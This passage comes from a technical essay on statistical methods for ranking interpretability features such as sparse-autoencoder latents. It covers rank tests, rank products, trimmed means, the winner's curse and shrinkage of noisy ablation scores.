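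In the note's other case, the average probability of the intended answer rose smoothly as steering strength increased, but steering had the opposite effect on a significant fraction of the examples. The note gives no figures for how often this happens, and it covers only two cases. But combining prompts on which a feature has a positive effect with prompts on which it does nothing always gives a positive average.

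Ranks reduce this problem but don't remove it. They favour a feature that helps moderately on every prompt over one that helps a lot on a few. But a mean rank of 3 can come from third place on every prompt or from first place on half of them and fifth on the other half, so the note recommends reporting the variance along with the mean. If the prompts come from a few known templates, averages for each template are more informative. Searching through many splits for a pattern is unreliable, because with enough splits one will appear by chance.

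### What ranking within prompts gains

Ranking limits how much a single score can matter. If B's score on prompt 5 were 90 instead of 40, its mean score would rise from 8.4 to 18.4, while its mean rank would stay at 3.0. This is especially useful for log-odds, which have no upper limit.

Ranking also gives each prompt equal weight, which stops a few prompts from determining the whole list. Suppose that on nine prompts the model is nearly certain of its answer, so the features' scores have a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. On a tenth prompt the model is undecided, and the standard deviation is 5 points. If the scores on different prompts are unrelated, the tenth prompt accounts for about 99% of the variance of the features' average scores, so averaging all ten prompts is hardly different from using the tenth alone.

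Equal weight can be a disadvantage, because errors in the gradient estimates may largely determine the order on the nine other prompts. A researcher could instead divide each prompt's scores by their standard deviation, which also gives the prompts equal weight but preserves the relative sizes of the effects. Neither method can recover the real order on a prompt where the errors are larger than the differences between features.

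The most exact advantage concerns the choice of scale. Let $g$ be any increasing function of the probability, such as the logarithm or the log-odds. The score on that scale is

$$s_{ij} = g(p_i) - g\!\left(p_i^{(-j)}\right).$$

On a given prompt, $g(p_i)$ is the same for every feature, so all these scales rank the features in the same order, from the one whose ablation leaves the lowest probability to the one whose ablation leaves the highest. Changing the scale also preserves the order of gradient attribution estimates, since it multiplies all the estimates on a prompt by the same positive number, $g'(p_i)$. Switching between probability and log-odds can reverse the order of two features' average scores without changing their average per-prompt ranks.

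This invariance doesn't extend to the logit difference between two answers, which depends on the probability of the wrong answer as well. It also fails when researchers rank by absolute score. If the starting probability is 0.90, an ablation that lowers it to 0.80 changes the probability more than one that raises it to 0.98 (0.10 against 0.08), but changes the log-odds less (0.81 against 1.69). The Wilcoxon test isn't fully invariant either, because it orders scores from prompts with different starting probabilities. Changing the scale can change that order, though not the sign of any score.

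### How much data the Wilcoxon test wastes

Replacing scores with ranks discards information, so rank tests may need more prompts. Statisticians measure this loss by relative efficiency, which compares how many observations two tests need to perform equally well in large samples. If the Wilcoxon test has an efficiency of 0.9 relative to the t-test, which uses the mean and standard deviation, then it needs 1,000 observations to perform as well as the t-test does with 900.

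For scores with density $f$ and variance $\sigma^2$, this efficiency is

$$12\,\sigma^2\left(\int f(x)^2\,dx\right)^2.$$

For a normal distribution, the asymptotic efficiency of the Wilcoxon test relative to the t-test is $3/\pi$, or about 0.955. *Efficiency of nonparametric e-tests (2022)* describes this as wasting about one observation in 22. Hodges and Lehmann (1956) proved in *The Efficiency of Some Nonparametric Competitors of the t-Test* that the efficiency never falls below 0.864, whatever the shape of the distribution. Hallin, Swan and Verdebout (2013) explain in *On Hodges and Lehmann's "6/π Result"* that using ranks therefore wastes at most 13.6% of the observations, while the possible gain has no upper limit.

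The gain comes from heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme scores are common. Lecture notes by Breheny list an efficiency of 1.5 for the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal. The formula gives a larger gain for data with occasional glitches. If 95% of a feature's scores come from a normal distribution and 5% come from one with the same centre but ten times the standard deviation, the efficiency is about 4.8, so the Wilcoxon test needs roughly a fifth as many prompts as the t-test.

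These figures don't transfer directly to choosing features, because they assume large samples and describe detecting a shift in one feature's scores, not sorting thousands of features. They also assume that both tests detect the same shift. A feature such as B may have an average effect of 8 points and a median effect of 1 point. The Wilcoxon test can estimate the centre of B's scores precisely and still be a poor guide to its average effect. So the results support using ranks when extreme scores are mostly errors, but provide little evidence about rare features whose extreme scores are real.

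### Rank products for few replicates

Geneticists met a similar selection problem two decades ago. A microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes at once, and laboratories often had only a few noisy replicates from which to find the genes whose activity had changed. Breitling, Armengaud and colleagues (2004), in *Rank products*, proposed ranking the genes within each replicate and multiplying each gene's ranks. With prompts as replicates and $m$ features, the calculation is

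$$RP_j = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{r_{ij}}{m}.$$

*Comparison and evaluation of methods for generating differentially expressed gene lists* explains that if every order were random, a gene would rank first among $m$ genes in all $n$ replicates with a probability of only $1/m^n$. Genes whose ranks have a small product are therefore unlikely to have ranked high by chance. Repeating the calculation with the order reversed finds the genes at the other end of the list.

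Breitling and colleagues found rank products reliable in highly noisy data and reported that the method could sharply reduce the number of replicates needed for reproducible results. A later study, *Analysis of differential gene expression in colorectal cancer and stroma*, cites reports that rank products perform as well as or better than methods based on the t-statistic when there are fewer than five replicates. One reason is that rank products don't require estimating each gene's variance. With three or four replicates, some genes will have very similar values across replicates by chance, and the t-statistic then divides by a standard deviation that is much too small.

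In the table of four features, the products of the ranks are 4 for A, 24 for C, 144 for B and 576 for D, which gives the same order as the mean ranks. With thousands of features, the two methods can give very different orders. Suppose one of 16,384 features ranks 5th on four prompts and 8,000th on a fifth. Its mean rank is 1,604, worse than that of a feature that ranks 1,500th on all five. One bad prompt puts the first feature behind the second, even though ranks are supposed to limit the influence of single prompts. The rank product places the first feature far ahead, because the geometric mean of its ranks is about 22, compared with 1,500 for the second.

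Rank products have the opposite weakness. A feature that ranks first of 16,384 on half the prompts and last on the other half has a geometric mean rank of $\sqrt{16{,}384} = 128$, which places it ahead of a feature that ranks 150th on every prompt. The erratic feature also scores 128 when ranks are counted from the bottom. Its mean rank of about 8,192 correctly places it in the middle.

Normal scores avoid both problems. They replace each rank with the value at that position in a standard normal distribution, so differences between ranks matter more near the two ends. The feature with one bad prompt averages about 2.8, compared with 1.3 for the feature that always ranks 1,500th and 0 for the erratic feature. Hallin and colleagues review large-sample comparisons in which, under mild conditions on the distribution, tests based on normal scores are never less efficient than the t-test.

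The probability of $1/m^n$ is much less reliable for SAE latents than it appears, because it assumes that every feature without a real effect is equally likely to take any rank. Latents that fire often or strongly have more variable scores, so they reach the top and bottom ranks more often by chance. A small rank product may therefore show only that a latent's scores are noisier than most.

### Ties among sparse features

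Under zero-ablation, all the inactive latents tie at zero, a difficulty that microarrays mostly don't have. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents, and on each prompt 200 have positive scores, 200 have negative scores and the other 15,984 score zero. The usual rule gives tied features the average of the positions they occupy, here 8,192.5.

Among sparse features, the mean rank depends mostly on how often a feature supports the output and hardly at all on the size of its effect. For example, a latent that fires on only one of five prompts, but has the largest effect there, has a mean rank of about 6,554 and cannot make the list. A latent with a tiny positive effect on every prompt, always the smallest of the 200, has a mean rank of 200.

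Mean-ablation replaces most of these ties with tiny positive or negative scores. This can make the problem worse, because ranking spreads these thousands of scores over thousands of positions, as if their differences were meaningful.

The average effects of sparse latents often depend on a few prompts. Guo and colleagues found that, in the gradient formula for zero-ablation, the covariance term was larger than the product of the averages in 17 to 52% of cases, depending on the model. In 4 to 26% of cases, it reversed the sign of the total. For such latents, the prompts they fire on matter a great deal, and a high score on one prompt isn't good evidence of an error.

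The ROC-AUC has the same problem when applied to sparse activations. Suppose a latent fires on 10% of the texts that show a behaviour and on no others. When texts with the behaviour are compared with texts without it, 90% of the comparisons are ties because the latent fires on neither text. Counting each tie as half gives a ROC-AUC of 0.55, below the minimum of 0.6 that Ma and colleagues used. The latent would have to fire on at least 20% of the texts that show the behaviour to pass.

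One solution is to rank a latent only on the prompts where it fires. This measures how strongly the latent acts when active, and researchers can report separately how often it is active. It doesn't help much with very small samples, where a rare latent may fire only once or never.

### The smallest possible p-value

Rank tests across prompts also have a minimum p-value. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test computes its p-value from every combination of signs the scores could have had. Five nonzero scores have $2^5 = 32$ combinations, and all positive and all negative are the two most extreme. The smallest two-sided p-value is therefore $2/32 = 0.0625$, so no feature can reach the usual 5% level on five prompts, however large and consistent its effect.

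Features A and C both have this minimum p-value because all their scores are positive, so the test doesn't distinguish between them. A feature that scored 40 on every prompt would have the same p-value. B has only three nonzero scores, so its p-value is 0.25 after the usual removal of zeros.

The problem grows when researchers test every feature of an SAE. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real? (2025)* points out that measuring the effects of interventions doesn't address the multiple-testing problem that arises with thousands of features. If 16,384 features had no real effect and their nonzero scores were symmetric noise, about 512 would have all five scores positive by chance. These would tie for first place, so a top-100 list would be an arbitrary selection from them.

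The Bonferroni correction guards against such accidents by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. For 16,384 features at the 5% level, each feature needs a p-value of about 0.000003. The smallest possible value for $n$ nonzero scores is $2^{1-n}$, so

$$2^{1-n} \le \frac{0.05}{16{,}384}$$

requires at least 20 prompts. For 2 million latents, the minimum is 27. These are the numbers at which a feature can just pass if all its scores have the same sign, and one small score in the wrong direction is enough to make it fail. A latent that fires on one prompt in twenty would need about 400 prompts to get 20 nonzero scores.

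The Mann–Whitney test also has a minimum p-value. With five prompts in each of two groups, there are 252 ways to divide the ten prompts, so the smallest two-sided p-value is $2/252$, or about 0.008. Passing the same correction for 16,384 features takes at least 11 prompts per group.

A researcher who only wants a list of candidates doesn't need significant p-values, but the limit shows how little information a handful of prompts provides when a test uses only the order of each feature's own scores. The t-test has no such limit and would give a p-value of about 0.0002 for A's consistent scores. That smaller p-value depends on the assumption that the scores are approximately normal, which five prompts are far too few to check.

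### Medians and trimmed means

Some statistics limit the influence of extreme scores without converting anything to ranks. The median uses only the middle score. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. With five prompts, dropping one score at each end is a 20% trim. The median and trimmed mean are still in percentage points, so they indicate the size of an effect.

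| Feature | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | 4.7 | 5 |
| B | 8.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
| C | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |

Both give the order A, C, B, D, the same as the mean ranks. The median loses more efficiency when the data have no outliers. Mood calculated in *On the Asymptotic Efficiency of Certain Nonparametric Two-Sample Tests* that, with normal data, a test based on the median has an efficiency of about 64%, against 95% for the rank test. Also with normal data, a mean with 20% trimmed from each end has an efficiency of about 87%, and one with 10% trimmed has about 94%.

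Another option is the Hodges–Lehmann estimate, which is the median of the averages of all pairs of scores, including each score paired with itself. For normal data, it has the same 95.5% efficiency as the Wilcoxon test, and it keeps the original units. In the table, it gives 5 for A, 1 for B, 3.5 for C and 0.5 for D.

For sparse features, these statistics become zero at different firing rates. The median is zero for any feature that fires on fewer than half the prompts. The Hodges–Lehmann estimate is zero in large samples if a feature with only positive effects fires on fewer than about 29% of prompts. A 10% trimmed mean is zero only for a feature that fires on fewer than 10% of prompts, although it also underestimates features that fire somewhat more often. A 5% trim would protect a list from one bad prompt in 20 and still keep some of the effect of a feature that fires on one prompt in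 10.

Unlike per-prompt ranks, all three depend on the choice between probability and log-odds and give prompts unequal weight. If a few prompts have much larger effects than the rest for all features, a researcher can first divide each prompt's scores by their typical absolute size among the active features. The trimmed mean of the rescaled scores then limits the influence of unusual prompts and unusual scores, and a feature with twice another's effect on every prompt still gets twice its score.

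## What information ranking discards

Suppose the three features in one list score 0.30, 0.02 and 0.019, and the three in another score 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28. Both lists have the ranks 1, 2 and 3, but the top feature accounts for 88% of the total score in the first list and 34% in the second. A researcher could reasonably stop after one feature in the first list but has no natural place to stop in the second. Any rule that sets the length of the list by a threshold or by a share of the total effect therefore requires the scores.

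### Gaps between scores

*Interpreting Interpretations* (Wang, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that computes $2x_1 + x_2$, with both inputs equal to 1. Any scores that put $x_1$ above $x_2$ give the right order, so scores of 100 and 1 do as well as 2 and 1, although $x_1$ contributes only twice as much as $x_2$.

Averaging per-prompt ranks recovers some of the lost information, because features with similar scores change order from one prompt to the next. Suppose each score has an independent, normally distributed error on each prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The expected mean ranks are then 1.00, 2.47 and 2.53 in the first list, and 1.32, 2.00 and 2.68 in the second. The mean rank reflects the size of a gap relative to the variation between prompts. Once a feature ranks first on nearly every prompt, a larger lead barely changes its mean rank, so leads of 0.05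 and 0.28 both give 1.00.

### The zero point

A ranking always puts some feature first, even when no feature matters. Three features that score 0.0003, 0.0001 and −0.0002, each with a standard error of 0.0005, rank first, second and third, just as three features with large effects would. A feature can also rank last and still support the output almost as strongly as the top one, as when three features score 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28.

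Ranking removes any error that shifts every score equally, but it also removes any real effect that all the features share. If ablating any one of four attention heads lowers the target's probability by 5 points on average, with equal noise, each head has an expected mean rank of 2.5, the same as if none of them had an effect. If the rankings on different prompts agree, the features' effects must differ, so at least one feature has an effect. But the ranks can't show which features have one, or how large it is.

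Losing the zero point matters less for SAE latents under zero-ablation. Most of them score exactly zero on any given prompt, so a latent near the top of the ranking must have a positive score on that prompt. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also keeps the zero point, since it uses the signs of a feature's own scores.

### Removing several features at once

If effects add up, removing the second and third features together does less than removing the first feature in the first list (0.039 against 0.30), but more in the second list (0.57 against 0.30). The two lists have identical ranks, so no calculation that uses only ranks can distinguish these cases.

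Adding up scores is only an approximation, though, and on the probability scale it can give impossible results. Suppose the target starts at a probability of 0.90, and ablating either of two features lowers it to 0.40. The two scores sum to 1.00, which is more than the starting probability. If the effects add up in log-odds instead, ablating both features leaves a probability of 0.05, a fall of 0.85.

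When features are redundant, their individual scores don't add up to the effect of removing them together, whatever scale the scores use. Wang and colleagues use a model that outputs the larger of two inputs, both equal to 1. Setting either input alone to zero changes nothing, so both score zero, but setting both to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0.

How well the sum of individual effects predicts their combined effect depends on the features and how many a researcher removes. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) took the 16 most active latents on each prompt, removed random subsets of them and fitted one effect per latent. They used sums of these effects to predict the output for other subsets. The average Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of two sets of numbers, was 0.978 across 18 combinations of model and behaviour.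 Adding a term for every pair of latents raised it to 0.996. Sums worked much less well for combinations of 16 steering directions in Llama-3.1 8B, with a correlation of 0.587, or 0.779 with pair terms.

Ma, Mei and Sala fitted their effects to the removal of whole subsets. Scores from ablating one component at a time can be much worse at predicting the effect of removing many together. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, removed a random 5% of the 22,720 convolutional filters in an image classifier, or about 1,100 filters. Predictions made by summing single-ablation scores had a correlation of 0.34 with the measured outputs, compared with 0.65 for scores fitted to 100,000 random removals. Researchers can therefore use the magnitudes of ordinary ablation scores to predict the effect of removing a set of features, but they should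 check the prediction by removing the set.

### Other tasks and other pools

Ranking discards the size of each effect. Ablating the feature ranked 5th on one task may lower the answer's probability by 12 percentage points, while ablating the feature ranked 5th on another task lowers it by 0.1 points. If the same feature is 5th on both tasks, its average rank is 5, as if it mattered equally on both. The number of features ranked also matters, since 5th among 12 attention heads is a much weaker result than 5th among 16,384 latents. Dividing the rank by the number of features corrects for this, but not for the difference in effects. Scores aren't perfectly comparable across tasks or models either, because a change in probability depends on the starting probability, but they have a common unit.

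Within a single task, a feature's rank also depends on which other features are in the pool. Adding ten stronger features moves a feature from 3rd to 13th without changing its effect. With average ranks, adding another feature can even reverse the order of two that were already there. The scores in the following example are in percentage points.

| Feature | Score on prompts 1 to 3 | Score on prompts 4 and 5 | Mean score | Mean rank without C | Mean rank with C |
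|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | – | 2.6 |

A ranks ahead of B until C joins the pool. On prompts 4 and 5, C ranks between B and A and pushes A from second place to third, which puts B ahead overall. The rank product also reverses, because A's product rises from 4 to 9 while B's stays at 8. A researcher can cause such reversals by discarding latents that rarely fire, or by ranking attention heads and latents together. Neither choice changes the mean scores of A and B, because each feature gets its own ablation run.

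Scores lose this independence when adding features requires retraining the network. In *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics*, Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish influenza-infected lung cells from uninfected ones by their proteins and metabolites (the small molecules that cells make and use). They scored each molecule by its average absolute SHAP value, an estimate of how much an input contributes to a prediction. Then they added between 100 and 4,000 features of random noise to the metabolite data, trained new networks and scored the original molecules again.

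The noise changed both the scores and the ranks. Agreement with the original ranking generally stayed high but fell as the number of noise features grew. The top metabolites also moved down in a joint ranking with the molecules from the other data set. Claborne and colleagues attribute this to a fall in the metabolites' scores relative to those molecules, so the drop was not caused only by noise features taking up places in the list.

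When Claborne and colleagues ranked the metabolites only against each other, the variation between training runs looked much the same with and without noise. They suspect that noise changes the ranks in any one run but leaves each molecule's distribution of ranks over many runs roughly the same. That distribution can be wide. A molecule near the top in one run sometimes fell below the median in another that differed only in its random starting weights. The study covers one type of network and small data sets, and it added noise during training, whereas a researcher who adds candidates to a pool leaves the model unchanged. Still, it shows that a feature can fall in rank because its own score changed as well as because new candidates were added, and the scores are needed to tell which happened.

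### Tests of order and tests of proportion

Tests for evaluating attribution scores can be divided the same way. Wang and colleagues made this distinction in 2020 for image classifiers, where the features are pixels. An ordering test removes pixels from the highest score downwards and checks how fast the output falls. A proportionality test selects two groups of pixels, one from the top of the list and one from the bottom, that each make up the same share of the total positive score. Removing either group should then have the same effect.

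For example, suppose three features score 4, 2 and 2. If removing the first lowers the output by 10 points, and removing the other two together lowers it by 2, the scores pass an ordering test. They fail the proportionality test, because the first feature's score equals the other two combined but its effect is five times as large.

A more recent test of order is the top-$k$ drop. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use it to evaluate scores for parts of a prompt, such as sentences. If $X$ is the prompt and $Y$ the model's response, then

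$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X_{-k}),$$

where $X_{-k}$ is the prompt without its $k$ highest-scoring parts. The result depends only on which parts are among the top $k$. Replacing the scores with ranks changes nothing, and neither does rearranging the order within the top $k$.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) also uses magnitudes. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced it for methods that score training examples by their influence on a model's output. They retrain the model on random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$ of the data and measure the output $f(S_j)$ each time. The prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores $\tau_i$ of the examples in it, and the LDS is the Spearman correlation $\rho$ between outputs and predictions:

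$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{f(S_j)\big\}_{j=1}^{M},\ \Big\{\sum_{i \in S_j}\tau_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{M}\Big).$$

Cohen-Wang and colleagues apply the same test to prompts by removing random sets of parts instead of retraining.

Ranks are a poor substitute for scores in this sum. If the features in each of the two opening lists get 3, 2 and 1 points for their ranks, the second and third together get the same 3 points as the first in both lists. If effects are additive, they should together get far less than the first in one list and nearly twice as much as the first in the other.

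The LDS adds score magnitudes to make predictions but then compares only the order of those predictions, so multiplying every score by ten leaves the LDS unchanged. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that a rank correlation can't show whether predicted changes have the right magnitude. A high LDS is therefore evidence about the relative sizes of the scores, and a researcher who wants to state an effect in percentage points also has to compare predicted and measured changes directly.

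Interactions that individual scores cannot represent also lower a method's LDS. In one experiment with eight groups of training data, a nonlinear model's direct predictions of retraining results had a Spearman correlation of 0.738 with the measured results. When the researchers reduced that model to one score per group and summed the scores, the correlation fell to 0.386.

### When the lost gap is smaller than the error

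One argument for ranks is that a magnitude is informative only to the extent that it exceeds its error. In the first list, the second and third features differ by 0.001. If each score has a standard error of 0.01 and the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of 0.014, so discarding this gap loses no useful information. The gap of 0.28 between the first and second features is 20 times its standard error, so discarding it does lose information. In the second list, neighbouring features differ by 0.01, or 0.7 standard errors, so even their order is uncertain.

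This reply is correct for comparisons between two features, but ranking also turns a meaningless gap into a full place in the list, so second and third look as different as first and second. Reporting the scores, 0.020 and 0.019, with their standard errors makes the near-tie obvious.

Ranking also discards the magnitudes needed to estimate the total effect of a group of features, which can be clear even when the individual effects are not. Suppose a researcher picks 100 features in advance, each with a true effect of 0.002 and a standard error of 0.004. No single score can be reliably distinguished from zero, but if the errors are independent, the total effect of 0.2 has a standard error of only 0.04. Features scored on the same prompts often have correlated errors, which can make the standard error of the total much larger, up to 0.4. Choosing the 100 features for their high scores would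 also inflate the estimated total.

Noise in a magnitude can often be estimated and corrected. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, studied how random variation between training runs lowers the LDS. Let $\lambda$ be the variance of the output between runs on the same subset, divided by the variance of the expected output between subsets. For an ordinary correlation and $R$ runs per subset, the expected relation is

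$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

The median $\lambda$ was 3.43 for an image classifier and 0.19 and 0.39 for two language tasks. At 3.43, a true correlation of 0.60 would appear as 0.29 with one run per subset and as 0.46 with five. Spearman correlations shrink in a similar way if the data are roughly normal, so converting to ranks doesn't prevent this. Vary and colleagues estimated the noise from as few as two runs per subset and removed most of the distortion. Their correction uses variances, which a researcher can't calculate from ranks alone.

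A compromise is to divide each effect by its standard error before sorting. Shah and colleagues did this to find components that matter for one group of images, $T$, but not for a reference group, $R$. With $\mu$ for a component's average score in a group, $\sigma$ for its standard deviation and $n$ for the number of images, they sorted components by

$$t = \frac{\mu_T - \mu_R}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2/n_T + \sigma_R^2/n_R}}$$

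and ablated the top or bottom $k$. Removing just eight of the 22,720 filters lowered the classifier's accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20%, with overall accuracy preserved.

The $t$ statistic gives little weight to gaps that noise could explain, but it measures certainty more than size. An effect of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.001 has a $t$ of 20, so it ranks above an effect of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.05, which has a $t$ of 6. Both effects are well established, but that order is wrong for a researcher who wants the largest effects.

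Researchers can use a list of features to search for candidates, estimate effects or build circuits. Only the search for candidates can do without magnitudes, and only if the researcher has already fixed the length of the list and has evidence that some of the features matter. Estimating effects requires magnitudes, and so does building a circuit, because the researcher has to decide how many features are enough. The researcher could instead add features in rank order and measure the circuit's performance after each addition, but those measurements are magnitudes too.

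## Why noisy features fill both ends of the list

A feature's average score is its true effect plus an error, so sorting features by score partly sorts them by error. The features at the two ends are therefore the most likely to have scores that are too extreme. With thousands of features and few prompts, errors alone can produce a convincing list.

### The largest of 16,384 errors

Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents, none of which has any effect, and their average scores have independent normal errors with the same standard error. If $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a normal distribution below $t$ standard errors, the expected number of scores above $t$ is

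$$m\,\bigl(1-\Phi(t)\bigr), \qquad m = 16{,}384.$$

This gives about 22 scores above 3 standard errors and 0.5 above 4. The probability that all $m$ scores are below $t$ is $\Phi(t)^m$, so the expected largest score is about 4 standard errors. By symmetry, the expected smallest score is about −4 standard errors.

In the earlier example with 25 prompts, the standard error was 0.01, so the top latent would score about 0.04 and the bottom one about −0.04. The usual 95% interval for the top latent would run from 0.02 to 0.06 and exclude zero. With 400 prompts, the two scores would shrink to about 0.01 and −0.01, but the intervals would also narrow and still exclude zero.

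The extremes grow slowly with the number of features. For 2 million latents, the expected largest score is about 5 standard errors. Under zero-ablation, latents that never fire score exactly zero, so only those that fire at least once count towards $m$. If 2,000 do, the expected largest score is about 3.4 standard errors. Correlation between the features' errors makes the number of scores beyond a given cutoff vary more from one set of prompts to the next, but doesn't change the expected number.

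### The winner's curse

The problem remains when some features have real effects. The errors average zero across all features, but their average is positive among the $k$ highest scores, because a positive error helps a feature reach the top. Statisticians call the resulting overestimate the winner's curse. Errors at the bottom of the list are mostly negative, so suppressing effects also look too strong.

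For example, suppose the latents' true effects are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, equal to the standard error. The 100 highest scores will average about 0.040, but the true effects of those 100 latents will average about 0.020, so half of the apparent effect is error.

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the same bias in online experiments at Meta, where analysts use the same data to choose a treatment and to estimate its effect. The bias grows with the sampling error and the selection threshold, and falls as the true effect grows.

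In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) separate errors of size from errors of sign. They imagine repeating a study many times and keeping only the statistically significant results. The exaggeration ratio, or Type M error, is the average absolute estimate among these results divided by the true effect. The Type S error rate is the share of these results with the wrong sign. If the true effect is 2.8 standard errors, a study has an 80% chance of a significant result, and the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12.

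A latent needs a more extreme score to make the top or bottom list than to be statistically significant. With 16,384 latents that are mostly noise, a list of about 20 at each end has cutoffs near 3 and −3 standard errors. The table below applies the same definitions to those cutoffs.

| True effect, in standard errors | Chance of reaching either list | Exaggeration ratio | Share on the wrong list |
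|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3% | 16 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 6.6 | 4% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 3.4 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 16% | 1.8 | under 0.1% |
| 4 | 84% | 1.1 | under 0.1% |

A feature with a small positive effect seldom reaches either list. When it does, its score is much too large in magnitude, and about one time in five it's listed among the suppressing features. Van Zwet and Cator (2020) proved the general pattern for significance tests in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*: the relative overestimate falls as the chance of a significant result rises. They also proved that when this chance is below 50%, the usual confidence interval for a significant result contains the true value less often than it should.

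These calculations need a plausible estimate of the true effect from outside the data, because the selected score is inflated. Gelman and Carlin's example is a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Earlier research on sex ratios suggested a true difference well below 1 point. If the true difference were 0.3 points, a significant result would have the wrong sign about 40% of the time and would exaggerate the effect 25-fold on average.

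### When rare features have larger errors

The errors are rarely equal in practice, because SAE latents fire at very different rates. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 SAEs with 16,384 latents, 64 active at each token, and compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Latents that reappeared with nearly every seed fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, and those that reappeared with almost none fired on 0.18%. At 0.18%, a latent would fire on about nine tokens in 100 prompts of 50 tokens each, so its score would usually depend on nine prompts or fewer.

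Many latents are much rarer. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) left out every latent with fewer than 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens. A latent that rare usually wouldn't fire on any of those 100 prompts.

From here on, a latent's score is its average effect over only the prompts where it fires. If that effect has a standard deviation of 0.04 across prompts, the score's standard error is 0.002 for a latent that fires on 400 prompts and 0.02 for one that fires on 4.

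Now suppose that 1,000 rare latents have no effect and a standard error of 0.02, while 20 common ones have a true effect of 0.03 and a standard error of 0.002. About 67 of the rare latents will score above 0.03, since that takes an error of only 1.5 standard errors. The 20 highest of these score above about 0.041. A common latent would need an error of more than 5 standard errors to score that high. The top 20 are therefore all latents with no effect, and their average score is about 0.048.

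Averaging over all prompts, with a score of zero wherever the latent is inactive, can reverse the imbalance. In a sample of 400 prompts, a latent that fires on 4 of them would have a standard error of only 0.0002, and latents that fire often would have larger errors. In either case, the features with larger errors will be overrepresented at both ends of the list.

Replacing the average scores with their ranks doesn't solve this problem, because it leaves the list unchanged. Ranking within each prompt and then averaging a latent's ranks over the prompts where it fires doesn't solve it either. If a latent's percentile ranks are random, their average has a standard error of 14 percentage points over 4 prompts, compared with 1.4 points over 400, so rare latents still reach the extremes by chance. A selection rule needs to use each latent's standard error to correct for this.

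### Dividing by the standard error

The simplest such rule sorts by the z-score, which is the average score divided by its standard error. In the example, the 20 common latents have z-scores of about 15, while the highest of the 1,000 rare ones is a little above 3, so the top 20 is now correct. The bottom 20 still consists of latents with no effect, and no rule can fix that, because none of the 1,020 latents suppresses the output.

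However, like the $t$ statistic that Shah and colleagues used, the z-score favors small effects with small errors. A common latent with a score of 0.010 and a standard error of 0.002 has a z-score of 5. A rare latent with a score of 0.08 and a standard error of 0.02 has a z-score of 4, so it ranks lower even though its score is eight times as large. The difference between the two scores is 0.07, about 3.5 times its standard error.

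One fix is to test each feature against the smallest effect that would matter, instead of against zero. With a minimum of 0.005, the common latent's effect is 2.5 standard errors above the minimum and the rare latent's is 3.75, so the rare latent ranks first. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a critique of Gelman and Carlin's measures, also recommends testing against a minimum effect. But the researcher has to choose that minimum, and a different choice can change the order.

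Estimated standard errors can also be much too small by chance, the same problem geneticists had with few replicates. If researchers estimate each rare latent's standard error from its own four scores, about 14 of the 1,000 latents with no effect will have z-scores above 4, whereas with the true standard error there would almost never be one. Pooling information about the variance across features partly solves this, as limma, a program for analysing gene activity, does for genes.

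### Shrinking noisy scores

Shrinkage pulls each score towards the average of all the features, and it pulls noisy scores further. The amount depends on the prior, which here means the distribution of true effects across all the features. If the prior is normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\omega$, the best estimate of a feature's true effect is

$$\hat\theta_j = \frac{\omega^2}{\omega^2 + \mathrm{SE}_j^2}\;\bar s_j.$$

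With a prior spread of $\omega = 0.02$, the common latent's score of 0.010 becomes 0.0099 and the rare latent's score of 0.08 becomes 0.04, so the rare latent now ranks first.

In the example with 1,020 latents, the same rule reduces the common latents' scores from 0.03 to about 0.0297. A rare latent would need a score of about 0.059, or 3 standard errors, to rank above them. One or two of the 1,000 rare latents will score that high, so the top 20 will be mostly right.

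If the prior is correct, shrinkage also removes the winner's curse. In the earlier case where the true effects and the errors had the same spread, the top 100 scores averaged 0.040. Shrinkage halves this to 0.020, the correct average.

Researchers don't know the prior, but they can estimate it from the scores of all the features. Errors make the scores vary more than the true effects do, so the simplest method is to subtract the average squared standard error from the variance of the scores, which gives an estimate of $\omega^2$. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.0141 and every standard error is 0.01, the estimate of $\omega$ is about 0.01.

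Another method works without assuming any shape for the prior. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) studies a formula that corrects a z-score using only the distribution of z-scores across all features:

$$E(\mu \mid z) = z + \frac{d}{dz}\log p(z).$$

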